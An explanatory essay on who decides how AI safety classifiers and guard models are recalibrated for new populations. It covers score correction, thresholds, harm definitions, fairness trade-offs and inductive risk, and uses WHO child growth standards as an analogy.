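# Who decides when a safety classifier is recalibrated for a new population

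## What is changed when a safety classifier is recalibrated?

A safety classifier is a model that scores content or behaviour for harm so that a system can allow, block, hide or escalate it. Newspapers and social networks run safety classifiers on readers' comments, and AI companies run them on conversations with chatbots. The AI companies often use a guard model, which is a safety classifier built from one language model to check the inputs or outputs of another. Each classifier reflects the examples its developers trained it on, and many are later used on a new population, meaning people of a language, country, dialect, age or other trait that those examples represented poorly or not at all. Recalibration, in the broad sense, means adjusting the classifier's scores, the point at which the system acts on a score, or the written rules about what counts as harmful. A change may correct an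 error or replace one judgment about acceptable speech with another, and outsiders can find it impossible to tell which.

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) point out in *TWGuard* that developers train most guard models mainly on English text. Because of differences in language, such a model may flag far more harmless messages in a new country than it did in its original one.

In one study, Perspective API tended to score German tweets as more toxic than their English translations, even though it officially supported German. The API is a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, that has scored online comments for "toxicity" since 2017. (Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day.) For *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The typical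 tweet scored 0.085 higher in German, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then simulated a site that removes everything scoring above 0.7, Perspective API's recommended cut-off. The site would remove about ten times as many tweets in German as in English.

Nobody labelled those tweets by hand, and translation software might soften an insult, so the gap alone cannot show which score was right. Two checks suggest that the German scores were wrong. Italian tweets hardly changed score when the team translated them into English, and summaries of random Wikipedia articles, which are unlikely to be abusive, also scored higher in German. The cause is still unknown because Jigsaw keeps the model closed. Neither umlauts nor particular words explained the gap, but ten exact score values accounted for more than 10% of all the German results, which looks like a fault inside the model.

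An operator in Germany who saw removals jump like this could reduce them in several ways, each of which changes a different part of the system.

### From a written rule to a blocked message

The chain starts with a harm definition, the written policy and labelling instructions for what counts as harmful. By the definition on Perspective API's *How it Works* page, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive someone out of the conversation. OpenAI's *Moderation* page, the documentation for a similar free service, lists thirteen categories with a short description of each. Some of the distinctions are narrow. For example, hateful content about chess players counts as harassment rather than hate because chess players are not a protected group.

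People then read examples and label each one under the definition, and the labels can start to depart from it at this stage. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found that Perspective's published definition requires both rudeness and a likely effect on other participants, while the labelling scheme let annotators mark a comment toxic on either ground alone. The classifier was therefore built on a looser definition than the one users read.

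Developers train the classifier on these labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that in the traditional design, the classifier has no direct access to the policy. It has to infer the rule from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones, so if the labels depart from the policy, the classifier will too.

A safety classifier outputs a score, which people often read as the probability that an item is harmful. That reading is safe only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the items scored 0.8 are harmful under the harm definition. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A classifier can put nearly every message on the correct side of its threshold and still give a score of 0.99 to messages that are harmful only 70% of the time. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026)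 measured calibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Their own guard model had an error of 0.0875 and Qwen3Guard, a strong competitor, had 0.1384, so the stated confidence was off by roughly 9 and 14 percentage points on average. Those figures come from safety benchmarks and do not show how large the gap would be in a new country.

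Calibration also depends on the base rate, the share of items in a population that are harmful under a given definition. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a sample in which half the comments were toxic. Hardly any real comment section has such a high share. Suppose a comment scored 0.7 has a 70% chance of being toxic in that sample. On a site where one comment in twenty is toxic, and the comments are otherwise alike, a comment with the same score has only about an 11% chance of being toxic.

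The system acts on any score at or above a threshold that the operator sets. Any threshold leaves some false positives, which are harmless items that the system flags, and some false negatives, which are harmful items that it misses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Researchers who used Perspective had some published guidance on thresholds, but other teams had validated those values for particular tasks and texts. Hartmann and colleagues say that in practice each study chose its own threshold without documenting the decision.

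The last step is to block the item, hide it, or pass it to a human reviewer. Both companies leave this choice to the customer. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. Its documentation includes a frame from a war film that scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. A film archive could reasonably allow that frame and a children's app could block it, even if both accept the scores.

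### Three ways to block fewer messages

Recalibrating a safety classifier can change what a score means (a score correction), the score at which the system acts (the threshold), or what counts as harm (the harm definition). Statisticians usually use "recalibration" only for the score correction, which is one reason discussions of it get confused.

In one example from Chu and colleagues, a user in Taiwan asks a chatbot to speak as Taiwan's president and give a thorough, neutral statement on the war between Russia and Ukraine, including its possible effects on the Taiwan Strait. Their annotators labelled the request safe, as legitimate civic discussion, but an existing guard model at its strict setting flagged it as unsafe.

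To see how an operator might let the request through, suppose a classifier gives it a score of 0.75, the system blocks anything at 0.70 or above, and the system has blocked 100 messages with about this score.

In a score correction, the operator asks local reviewers to label the 100 messages under the existing harm definition. They find only 30 harmful, so the score of 0.75 was too high for this population. The operator maps it down to 0.30, and the messages pass. The threshold stays at 0.70 because the operator's view of how to trade off the two kinds of error hasn't changed. Anyone who doubts the correction can check it by labeling a fresh sample under the same definition and counting the harmful messages.

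**Threshold.** This time the reviewers find 75 of the 100 messages harmful, as the score implied. The operator still raises the threshold to 0.80, because it has decided that in this country wrongly silencing 25 people is worse than letting 75 harmful messages through. The classifier's scores did not need correcting. More labelling would give a better estimate of how many harmful messages get through and how many people are wrongly silenced, but it could not show that the operator made the right trade-off.

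**Harm definition.** The reviewers again find 75 harmful messages, most of them because the policy forbids impersonating a head of government on the subject of a territorial dispute. The operator deletes that rule. Under the new policy the reviewers count 5 harmful messages, and after retraining the score falls to about 0.05. The other 70 have the same text as before but no longer count as harmful because the operator deleted the rule.

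| Change | Score afterwards | Threshold afterwards | Harmful messages among the 100 released | The operator's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score correction | 0.30 | 0.70 | 30 | The classifier overestimated harm in this population |
| Threshold | 0.75 | 0.80 | 75 | Wrongful blocks matter more here, relative to missed harm |
| Harm definition | 0.05 | 0.70 | 5 under the new definition, 75 under the old | Most of these messages should not count as harmful |

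A dashboard that counts blocked messages would show the same drop of 100 for every row. To tell the cases apart, an outsider would need the old and new scores, both thresholds, both versions of the policy, and a sample of labelled messages.

Recalibration often changes both how well a classifier interprets local language and how much it blocks. Retraining on local data is probably the most common way to change both at once. Chu and colleagues told their annotators to mark a prompt for blocking only if it carried a clear safety risk, and to leave prompts that were merely sensitive or controversial to the chatbot's own training. A classifier trained on those labels gets better at interpreting Taiwanese slang, but it also learns a decision about how much a filter should block. Its error rates on the local test data do not separate the two effects.

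A recalibration can also affect people who didn't ask for it. Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text prompts for testing language models, with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Anyone who had kept the same threshold now had a much more lenient filter. OpenAI warns its customers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, so custom policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration over time.

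Newer guard models make the harm definition far easier to change. A traditional classifier needs new labels and retraining when the policy changes. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released in October 2025, take a written policy as input together with the content, so a developer can redefine harm by editing a paragraph. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. Hartmann and colleagues worry that this design lets whoever writes the policy prompt choose the definition, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions.

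### References and standards

Specialists in child growth have two terms that apply to this problem, "reference" and "standard". A growth chart plots children's heights or weights at each age, and a health worker compares a child with the curve. A reference curve shows how a particular population measured at a particular time, while a standard curve shows how a population should measure.

In its 1995 report *Physical status*, an expert committee of the World Health Organization distinguished a reference from a standard. A reference gives a common basis for comparing populations, and "no inferences should be made about the meaning of observed differences". A standard includes the idea of a norm or a desirable target, and so it "involves a value judgement". *Challenges in Use of Adolescent Anthropometry for Understanding the Burden of Malnutrition* (Tumilowicz, Beal and colleagues, 2019) quotes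 both definitions.

The same growth curve can serve as a reference or as a standard. In their summary of the committee's work, de Onis and Habicht (1996) noted that WHO had earlier presented its reference values as free of value judgments. They accepted this for purely descriptive comparisons between populations. In most screening and monitoring, though, people treat the reference values as a level that children ought to reach, and so use the reference as a standard even if it isn't called one.

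Operators of safety classifiers can likewise slide from a reference, such as a chart of how messages from one country score, to a standard, such as a definition of harm. Suppose an operator sets a separate threshold for each country so that the system always blocks the top 1% of messages. This treats whatever is usual in a country as the measure of what is acceptable there, even though it looks even-handed and relies only on description. A country with a real surge of threats would have no larger a share of its messages blocked than a quiet one.

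Growth charts and medical devices are useful comparisons because health workers have faced this choice for decades, with measurable consequences. *Use of WHO Growth Standards Rather Than Locally Specific Linear Growth Curves* (Finaret and Taylor-Forde, 2025) cites research on the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of South America. A chart built from Tsimane children classed 0% of them as stunted (very short for their age), while the WHO standard classed 23% as stunted. Medical devices, unlike growth charts, can be checked against an independent measure of the true answer. For example, a sample of arterial blood can be used to check a pulse oximeter, the fingertip sensor that estimates oxygen in the blood.

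The comparison has one serious limit. Two nurses who disagree about what height is healthy can still agree on a child's height, but reviewers can't label a message as harmful until someone has defined harm. The new labels used to correct the scores are therefore a weaker check than a blood sample. Definitions also leave room for interpretation, and Hartmann and colleagues note that annotators' backgrounds and beliefs affect what they call toxic in contested cases. Two careful panels could apply the same policy to the same thousand messages and find different base rates of harm.

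## How much of a recalibration can statistics settle?

Once reviewers have labelled a sample of local messages, correcting a classifier's scores is routine statistical work, and two statisticians using the same labels should get nearly the same answer. Choosing a threshold, as in the Taiwanese example, also requires judging how bad each kind of mistake is. It is harder to say whether deciding how to label a borderline message, or which people to treat as one population, is a technical matter, because the decision affects who gets wrongly blocked.

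### Correcting scores with local labels

Most modern classifiers compute a number called a logit, which can take any positive or negative value, and then convert it into a score between 0 and 1. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of about 1.39, while a score of 0.50 means even odds and a logit of 0. Score correction adjusts the classifier's output without changing the classifier itself.

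*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compares several ways to recalibrate a model's scores. All of them need labelled examples that the developers kept out of training. In the simplest method, histogram binning, the statistician sorts those examples into groups by score and replaces each score with the share of its group that turned out to be harmful. The hypothetical correction for Taiwan, from 0.75 to 0.30, worked this way. Every group needs plenty of labels, however. If 30 out of 100 messages in a group are harmful, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 21% to 39%, and halving that margin takes four times as many labels.

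Platt scaling, also called logistic recalibration, uses the whole sample to estimate just two numbers, a and b:

new logit = a × old logit + b

A computer searches for the values of a and b that give the lowest total penalty across the labelled messages. The penalty for each message is small when the new score is close to the label and grows steeply when the score is confident and wrong. On average the penalty is lowest when the scores equal the true frequencies, so the statistician can fit the correction without deciding which kind of mistake is worse. The last step converts the new logits back into scores.

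Temperature scaling is simpler still, because it estimates only one number, T, and divides every logit by it. With T = 2, a score of 0.99 falls to 0.91 and a score of 0.80 falls to 0.67, while a score of 0.20 rises to 0.33. Everything moves towards 0.50, which is the right repair for a classifier that is too sure of itself in both directions. Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of the time were overconfident in this way, and that temperature scaling fixed the problem surprisingly well on most of their datasets. (Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, found similar overconfidence in guard models.)

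Temperature scaling is often unsuitable for a new population, though, because it can never move a score across 0.50. No value of T could have made the Taiwanese correction. Platt scaling can make that correction by setting a to 1 and b to about −1.95, which divides the odds of harm by seven for every message. A message with a score of 0.95 would then fall only to 0.73, and a system with a threshold of 0.70 would still block it.

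*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that temperature scaling is Platt scaling with no shift (b = 0), and that it preserves the classifier's ranking of items. Platt scaling also preserves the ranking as long as a is positive. Neither method can therefore correct a classifier that scores a friendly local greeting above a real threat. Recalibrated scores would reflect how poorly the classifier distinguishes the two, but the developers would have to retrain it or give it more context to improve that.

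The sample matters as much as the method. Guo and colleagues assume that the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the messages the classifier will meet later. An operator who labels only messages that users have reported will get a correction that fits reported messages. A purely random sample avoids this bias, but if 0.5% of messages are harmful, 1,000 random messages will contain only about five harmful ones, which is far too few to fit a reliable correction. Operators can label extra high-scoring messages to find more harmful examples, provided they weight the results back to the true proportions before fitting the correction.

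### When only the base rate differs

Sometimes an operator has good reason to believe that a new population differs in only one respect, which is that harmful messages are rarer or more common there. No new fitting is needed in that case. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a formula for the new probability, which is easiest to read in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

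Suppose a well-calibrated classifier gives a message a score of 0.80 in a population where 2% of messages are harmful. The old odds are 0.80 ÷ 0.20, or 4, and the old base-rate odds are 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.0204. In the new population only 0.5% of messages are harmful, so the new base-rate odds are 0.005 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.0050. The message's new odds are 4 × 0.0050 ÷ 0.0204, or about 0.98, so its score falls from 0.80 to about 0.50. On the logit scale, the formula adds the same constant to every score, which is Platt scaling with the slope a fixed at 1 and the intercept b calculated from the base rates.

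The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that a message is harmful are the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often messages like this one appear among harmful messages than among harmless ones. In the example, this ratio is 4 ÷ 0.0204, or 196. Elkan assumes that harmful messages look the same in both populations, and that harmless messages do too, so the ratio stays at 196 and only the base-rate odds have to change.

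Slang and dialect break this assumption. Suppose the message scored high because it contains a word that is nearly always an insult in the original population. In the new population, friends also use the word as a greeting, so messages like this one are only 10 times as common among harmful messages as among harmless ones. The true odds of harm are then 10 × 0.0050, or a chance of about 5%, but the formula would still give 50%. The formula can also underestimate the chance of harm, when the new population uses a coded threat that the classifier has never seen and scores as harmless. An operator can find either error only by labelling messages from the new population.

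Statisticians can estimate the new base rate even without labels. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes a procedure that Marco Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. The procedure starts from the old base rate, corrects every unlabelled message's score with the formula, and averages the corrected scores to get a new estimate of the base rate. It then repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing.

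This procedure is attractive because unlabelled messages cost almost nothing, but it depends heavily on the scores it starts from. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) says that it needs a fully calibrated classifier to reach the true base rate, and that the classifier must also be reasonably accurate on the new data, a condition that later work rarely mentions. According to *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017), the procedure still reaches the true base rate when harmful and harmless messages both look different from before, as long as the ratio between each kind of message's likelihood among harmful messages and its likelihood among harmless ones is unchanged. A greeting that the classifier mistakes for an insult changes that ratio.

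The procedure would then treat the classifier's error as a fact about people. For example, an operator who applied it to Perspective API's apparently inflated scores for German tweets would probably have concluded that German speakers write more toxic tweets, and the resulting "correction" would have raised their scores further.

### What a threshold says about the cost of mistakes

With well-calibrated scores, an operator can work out the best threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If a message has probability p of being harmful, blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, since the block is a mistake only if the message is harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Blocking is at least as good when

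(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to p ≥ C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN). The right-hand side is the threshold, t, that minimises expected cost. Elkan derives a more general version that also puts a value on correct decisions.

The right threshold depends only on how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. A threshold t on calibrated scores is justified if a false positive is t ÷ (1 − t) times as bad, so any threshold implies such a ratio, even if the operator never considered it. A threshold of 0.80 treats a false positive as four times as bad as a false negative, 0.50 treats the two as equally bad, and 0.25 treats a false positive as one third as bad.

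People who do consider the harm each error does can disagree widely. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates from criminal justice in which failing to identify someone who will reoffend is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as wrongly rating someone high-risk. By the formula, the lower estimate implies a threshold of about 0.28 and the higher one about 0.06, a gap that better risk scores would not narrow.

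Mistakes can also do more harm on some items than on others. Elkan's example is a bank approving or refusing credit card payments. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer, which Elkan counts as a $20 loss whatever the size of the payment, but approving a fraudulent one costs the bank the full amount. On his illustrative figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment only if the chance of fraud is above about 40%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. A moderation system with a single threshold ignores such differences and treats a missed death threat as no worse than a missed insult.

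The cost formula shows how large some threshold changes are. Suppose an operator lowers its threshold for one country from 0.80 to 0.25. (Meta, the owner of Facebook, has lowered a threshold for a single region.) The implied weight of a false positive, relative to a false negative, falls from 4 to one third, a twelvefold change. The operator still weighs the two errors as it did before only if the odds of harm at a given score have risen twelvefold. In that case, messages scored at 0.25 would be harmful 80% of the time.

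Anyone with access to the messages can test that claim by labelling a few hundred of them with scores near 0.25. If a higher base rate were the only cause, harmful messages would have to rise from 2% of the total to about 20%. A change in the messages may also explain only part of the recalibration. If half the messages near 0.25 turn out to be harmful, the odds there have tripled, from one third to 1. The change in the messages then accounts for a factor of three, and the operator is also willing to accept four times as many false positives for each false negative it avoids.

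The operator might reply that its values are the same but circumstances have changed, because missing a call to violence does more damage in a war than in peacetime. This could be true, and evidence about what happens after such posts would help assess it. But it differs from the claim that the scores were wrong, and labelling more messages would not test it.

All of this assumes calibrated scores. When an operator can't rely on its scores, it can test many thresholds on labelled local messages, add up the errors at each one, weighted by how bad they are, and keep the threshold with the lowest total, as the university lecture slides *Empirical Thresholding* recommend. In their example, on whether bank customers are good credit risks, the best threshold was well away from the theoretical 0.75. A new threshold can therefore compensate for miscalibrated scores, so a changed threshold isn't proof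 of changed values. But the operator still has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error before it can compare thresholds.

### Calibrated scores or equal error rates

Even if an operator corrects the scores for every country and uses the same threshold everywhere, the system's error rates will usually differ between countries. These are the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless messages that the system flags, and the false negative rate, which is the share of harmful messages that it misses.

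COMPAS is a tool that courts in the United States use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova then showed that both findings were correct and that the first followed from the second, because ratings that mean the same thing for both groups must produce unequal error rates when the groups reoffend at such different rates. In the data, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

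A small example shows the same thing for messages. A classifier scores each message either 0.80 or 0.05, and the system flags those that score 0.80. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both countries, but harmful messages are more common in country A. The last column shows what would happen in country B if a different classifier had the same error rates there as in country A.

| Per 1,000 messages | Country A | Country B | Country B with A's error rates |
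|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| Flagged messages | 200 | 40 | 110 |
| Flagged messages that are harmful | 160 (80%) | 32 (80%) | 64 (58%) |
| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | 40 of 800 (5%) | 8 of 920 (0.9%) | 46 of 920 (5%) |
| Harmful messages missed | 40 of 200 (20%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |

In the first two columns, a flag is equally strong evidence of harm in both countries. But a harmless message is almost six times as likely to be flagged in country A as in country B, and the system misses three times as large a share of harmful messages in country B. In the last column, both error rates are the same in the two countries, but a flag is much weaker evidence of harm in country B. A moderator who trusts flags from both countries equally will make more mistakes with those from country B.

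Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for harmful items in both groups, and the same average score for harmless items in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the classifier predicts perfectly.

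In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, b. It is also a weighted average of the mean score for harmful items, x, and the mean score for harmless items, y, so b = b × x + (1 − b) × y. If x and y are the same in both groups, this equation has only one solution for b, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0. In the table's example, harmful messages have an average score of 0.65 in country A and 0.35 in country B.

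The proof doesn't depend on how anyone computes the scores, so the same limit applies to human reviewers who assign probabilities. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes one more exception to Chouldechova's version, a tool that never makes a false positive. Any safety classifier that blocks a useful share of harmful messages will probably make some false positives.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a classifier can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. Developers can therefore reduce the trade-off by improving how well the classifier handles the local language, so that it makes fewer mistakes of both kinds.

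The theorem doesn't show which condition to drop, and Kleinberg and colleagues say they don't mean to recommend one. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) warns that trying to improve a risk tool can lead to difficult choices among the people affected. An operator who chooses equal error rates must still decide which groups should have them. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), an earlier version of Chouldechova's paper, found that equal overall rates can hide differences among defendants with similar criminal records. Similarly, a safety classifier could have equal false positive rates in two countries but a much higher rate for speakers of one dialect in one of them.

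### The argument from inductive risk

The division of labour that seems possible so far, in which statisticians supply calibrated scores and someone else judges how serious each kind of error is, resembles one that philosophers of science argued about in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that such a division doesn't work, because scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job and evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. They therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

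Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment, but concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. They should report probabilities and leave the decisions to the people who use them. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child needs more confidence in the batch than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey. Both can use the same probability that the batch is safe, but a simple verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" will be wrong for one of them.

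Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that to report that the probability is p is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p, which also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he conceded that Rudner's objection was among the most serious difficulties for his view, and that together the difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that his account doesn't resemble science as we know it. Electrodynamics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

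Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, made the argument more practical. By the time scientists have a probability to report, they have chosen methods, classified data and interpreted results, and a mistake in any of those choices can hurt people. Someone who receives only the final number can't revisit those choices.

Her most relevant case is a set of slides of rat livers. In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then counted the tumours. A pathologist working for the US Environmental Protection Agency reread the slides of the female rats' livers in 1980, and seven pathologists read them again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three readings gave different tumour counts. The seven pathologists used newly revised criteria but still disagreed so often that they settled the classification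 by majority vote. Their reading contributed to looser regulation in Maine.

Douglas argues that a pathologist who faces a borderline slide must choose whether to err toward calling it cancer or calling it harmless. The first choice protects the public but may needlessly burden industry, and the second does the opposite. She considers whether pathologists could avoid the problem by not knowing each rat's dose. That would help if the borderline slides were spread evenly over the dose groups, because the errors would roughly cancel out in the comparison. Here the borderline slides were concentrated at the higher doses, where other visible liver damage revealed the dose.

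Labelling messages is similar. Annotators can usually tell from the language which population a message comes from, and borderline cases may be more common in a population whose slang the policy's writers never considered. Score correction is also more sensitive to bias than the comparison between groups of rats, because it uses the actual share of harmful messages at each score, and a consistent lean among the annotators changes that share directly.

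Developers also make hidden choices earlier, when they build the classifier. In *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, Karaca (2021) argues that developers of models that sort items into two classes must make social value judgments when they set the costs of errors used in training. One of Elkan's theorems shows how such a judgment can become part of a score. If a developer quadruples the number of harmless examples in the training data, a system that blocks at 0.50 will behave like one that would otherwise have blocked at 0.80. An outsider would see a neutral-looking threshold of 0.50 and no sign that the system treats false positives as four times as bad as false negatives. Elkan advises training on the data as they are and applying the costs openly afterwards, which is close to what Jeffrey wanted. An operator can undo the change with the base-rate formula, but only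 if the developer kept a record of it.

The scope of the argument is still in dispute. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that people who look for values only in the data and the final decisions overlook value-laden choices in the design of the algorithm itself. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks some of these arguments are too hasty. He argues that even though data never fully determine a conclusion, social values need not fill the gap, since designers often have good reasons that concern only accuracy and reliable learning. But he agrees that applying those reasons in practice inevitably involves other value judgments. Karaca also mentions Wendy Parker's criticism that others had exaggerated how much values affect estimates of uncertainty in climate science, though she accepted that they may have some effect. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When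 Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the view that science should be free of values seems to have lost ground among philosophers since 2000.

### Where judgment enters a score

On thresholds, Rudner and Jeffrey agree that acting on uncertain evidence requires a judgment about how bad different mistakes would be. They differ only on whether the scientist should make that judgment. Neither position supports an operator who presents a new threshold as a purely technical result, unless the operator can show that the meaning of the scores has changed by a matching amount.

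Jeffrey's argument also counts against building the decision into the classifier. A film archive and a children's app are in much the same position as his doctor and his vet, and a single recommended cut-off will be wrong for at least one of them. Many guard models go further than recommending a cut-off. Liu and colleagues note that existing ones directly output only a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and that users must recover a probability from the model's internal numbers. A customer who sees only the verdict can't take into account how serious each kind of error would be in its own case.

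For score correction, Jeffrey's side has a strong case once the labels are fixed. The fitting procedure doesn't depend on which error is worse, and a doctor and a vet who both wanted calibrated scores would choose the same correction. Rudner's point about accepting a probability is a weaker objection here than it might seem, because the statistician can report a range, such as 21% to 39%, with the estimate. Somebody still has to decide when the sample is large enough to stop labelling, and the stakes of that decision should be higher for a filter on death threats than for one on mild swearing.

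The labels are a more serious problem, though how serious varies by case. Suppose 100 local messages all score 0.75, and reviewers find 20 clearly harmful, 60 clearly harmless and 20 borderline. The corrected score is 0.20 if they count every borderline message as harmless and 0.40 if they count every one as harmful. With a threshold of 0.70, the system releases the messages in both cases, so the borderline labels don't affect the outcome. With a threshold of 0.25, it releases the messages under the lenient labels and blocks them under the strict ones, so choosing between the labels means choosing whether to risk releasing harmful messages or blocking harmless ones. An operator can check whether the labels affect the outcome by computing the correction both ways and publishing both results.

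This fits a limit that Douglas sets on her own argument. She writes that scientists gain little by weighing the consequences of error when they have almost no chance of being wrong. She also doesn't think that values may decide what is true, since wanting something to be so is never evidence for it. An operator's wish for fewer blocks in some country therefore doesn't justify a lower estimate of harm there.

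Someone must also decide whose base rate to use in the formula. A teenager who writes in a regional dialect belongs to a country, a language community and an age group, and harmful messages may be rare in one of these and common in another. Each base rate gives the same message a different score, and each score could be well calibrated for its own group. With the numbers in the earlier example and a threshold of 0.70, the system would block a message from a writer in the first population but release an identical one from a writer in the second, purely because of how other people in each population behave. Statisticians can say which grouping predicts harm most accurately, but whether it is fair to judge writers by the behaviour of others in their group is a separate question, and the writers might reasonably expect a say in it.

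## Do healthy young children grow alike everywhere?

Nutrition researchers have argued for about fifty years over whether to treat the world's children as one population. If healthy children grow alike everywhere, a country whose children are short has a health problem, and a separate growth chart for that country would hide it. If healthy children grow differently from place to place, a single chart will wrongly label some of them as stunted and miss others who are ill. The argument is mostly about children under five, the only ages for which WHO has a growth standard.

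### The dispute before 2006

Jean-Pierre Habicht and colleagues made an early case for a common growth chart in the *Lancet* in 1974. As Finaret and Taylor-Forde summarise it, ethnic differences in young children's growth are small, if they exist at all, compared with the differences that come from poverty and environment. Goldstein and Tanner questioned a common chart in the same journal in 1980, and Graitcer and Gentry argued for one reference for all children a year later. Habicht went on to co-write the 1996 summary of WHO's advice on growth charts.

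Giving each ethnic group a chart made from its own well-nourished children was an obvious compromise but often impractical, according to United Nations University's *Methodology*, an old handbook chapter for people planning nutrition surveys. Many groups had no good data, and some were so poor that they had hardly any well-nourished children to measure. Where data existed, well-nourished children from different groups differed much less than rich and poor children within each group. The chapter therefore accepts charts of children of European origin for use in developing countries, but only "as rough approximations and not as targets".

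John Waterlow and colleagues, who proposed US data as the international reference in 1977, also allowed for local judgment. In a passage the chapter quotes, they wrote that if even well-nourished children in some population were shorter than American ones, it might be reasonable to set the target at 95% of the reference height. They added that such decisions "have to be taken locally".

This was a generous allowance, more than twice as large as the gaps in the later dispute. Researchers usually express such gaps in standard deviations (SD), a measure of spread; in a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people are within one SD of the average. On the US chart, 95% of the median height was at the 8th percentile for one-year-olds and the 12th for four-year-olds, so Waterlow's group would have let a country lower its target by 1.2 to 1.4 SD.

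WHO recommended the US chart for international use from the late 1970s. According to WHO's *Child growth standards* (2025), the chart described artificially fed children from a single country and tracked the rapid growth of early infancy poorly. Healthy breastfed babies follow a different curve, so many seemed to fall behind on this chart during their first year, and a health worker who trusted it might have advised a mother to stop breastfeeding. After a review in 1993, WHO concluded that it needed new curves, and its governing assembly agreed in 1994.

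### How WHO built a single standard

Between 1997 and 2003, teams in WHO's Multicentre Growth Reference Study measured 8,440 children in Pelotas in Brazil, Oslo in Norway, Muscat in Oman, Davis in California, and affluent neighbourhoods of Accra in Ghana and South Delhi in India (de Onis, Garza and colleagues, *WHO Child Growth Standards*, 2006). They followed 1,743 of the children from birth to the age of two, visiting each home 21 times, and measured the other 6,697 once, at ages from 18 months to almost six years.

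The aim was to show how children should grow, so the teams accepted only children with no apparent obstacle to growth. The mothers did not smoke, and the babies were single births, full-term and free of serious illness. Mothers of children followed from birth had to be willing to breastfeed exclusively or predominantly for at least four months and to continue some breastfeeding for a year. For children measured only once, three months of any breastfeeding was enough. In Ghana, India and Oman, the teams also screened families by education or income, using earlier surveys to find groups whose surroundings did not hold back growth. The teams did not use ethnicity to select children.

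The researchers then had to decide whether they could pool data from the six sites into one standard. They compared only length and height, because overfeeding increases children's weight much more than their length.

Their first test split up the variance, which is the square of the SD. Among the children followed from birth to age two, after adjusting for age and sex, differences between sites accounted for 3.4% of the variance in length, and differences between children at the same site accounted for 70.0%. The remaining 26.6% was variation within each child from visit to visit, including measurement error. De Onis and colleagues stress that individuals accounted for about twenty times as much of the variance as sites did.

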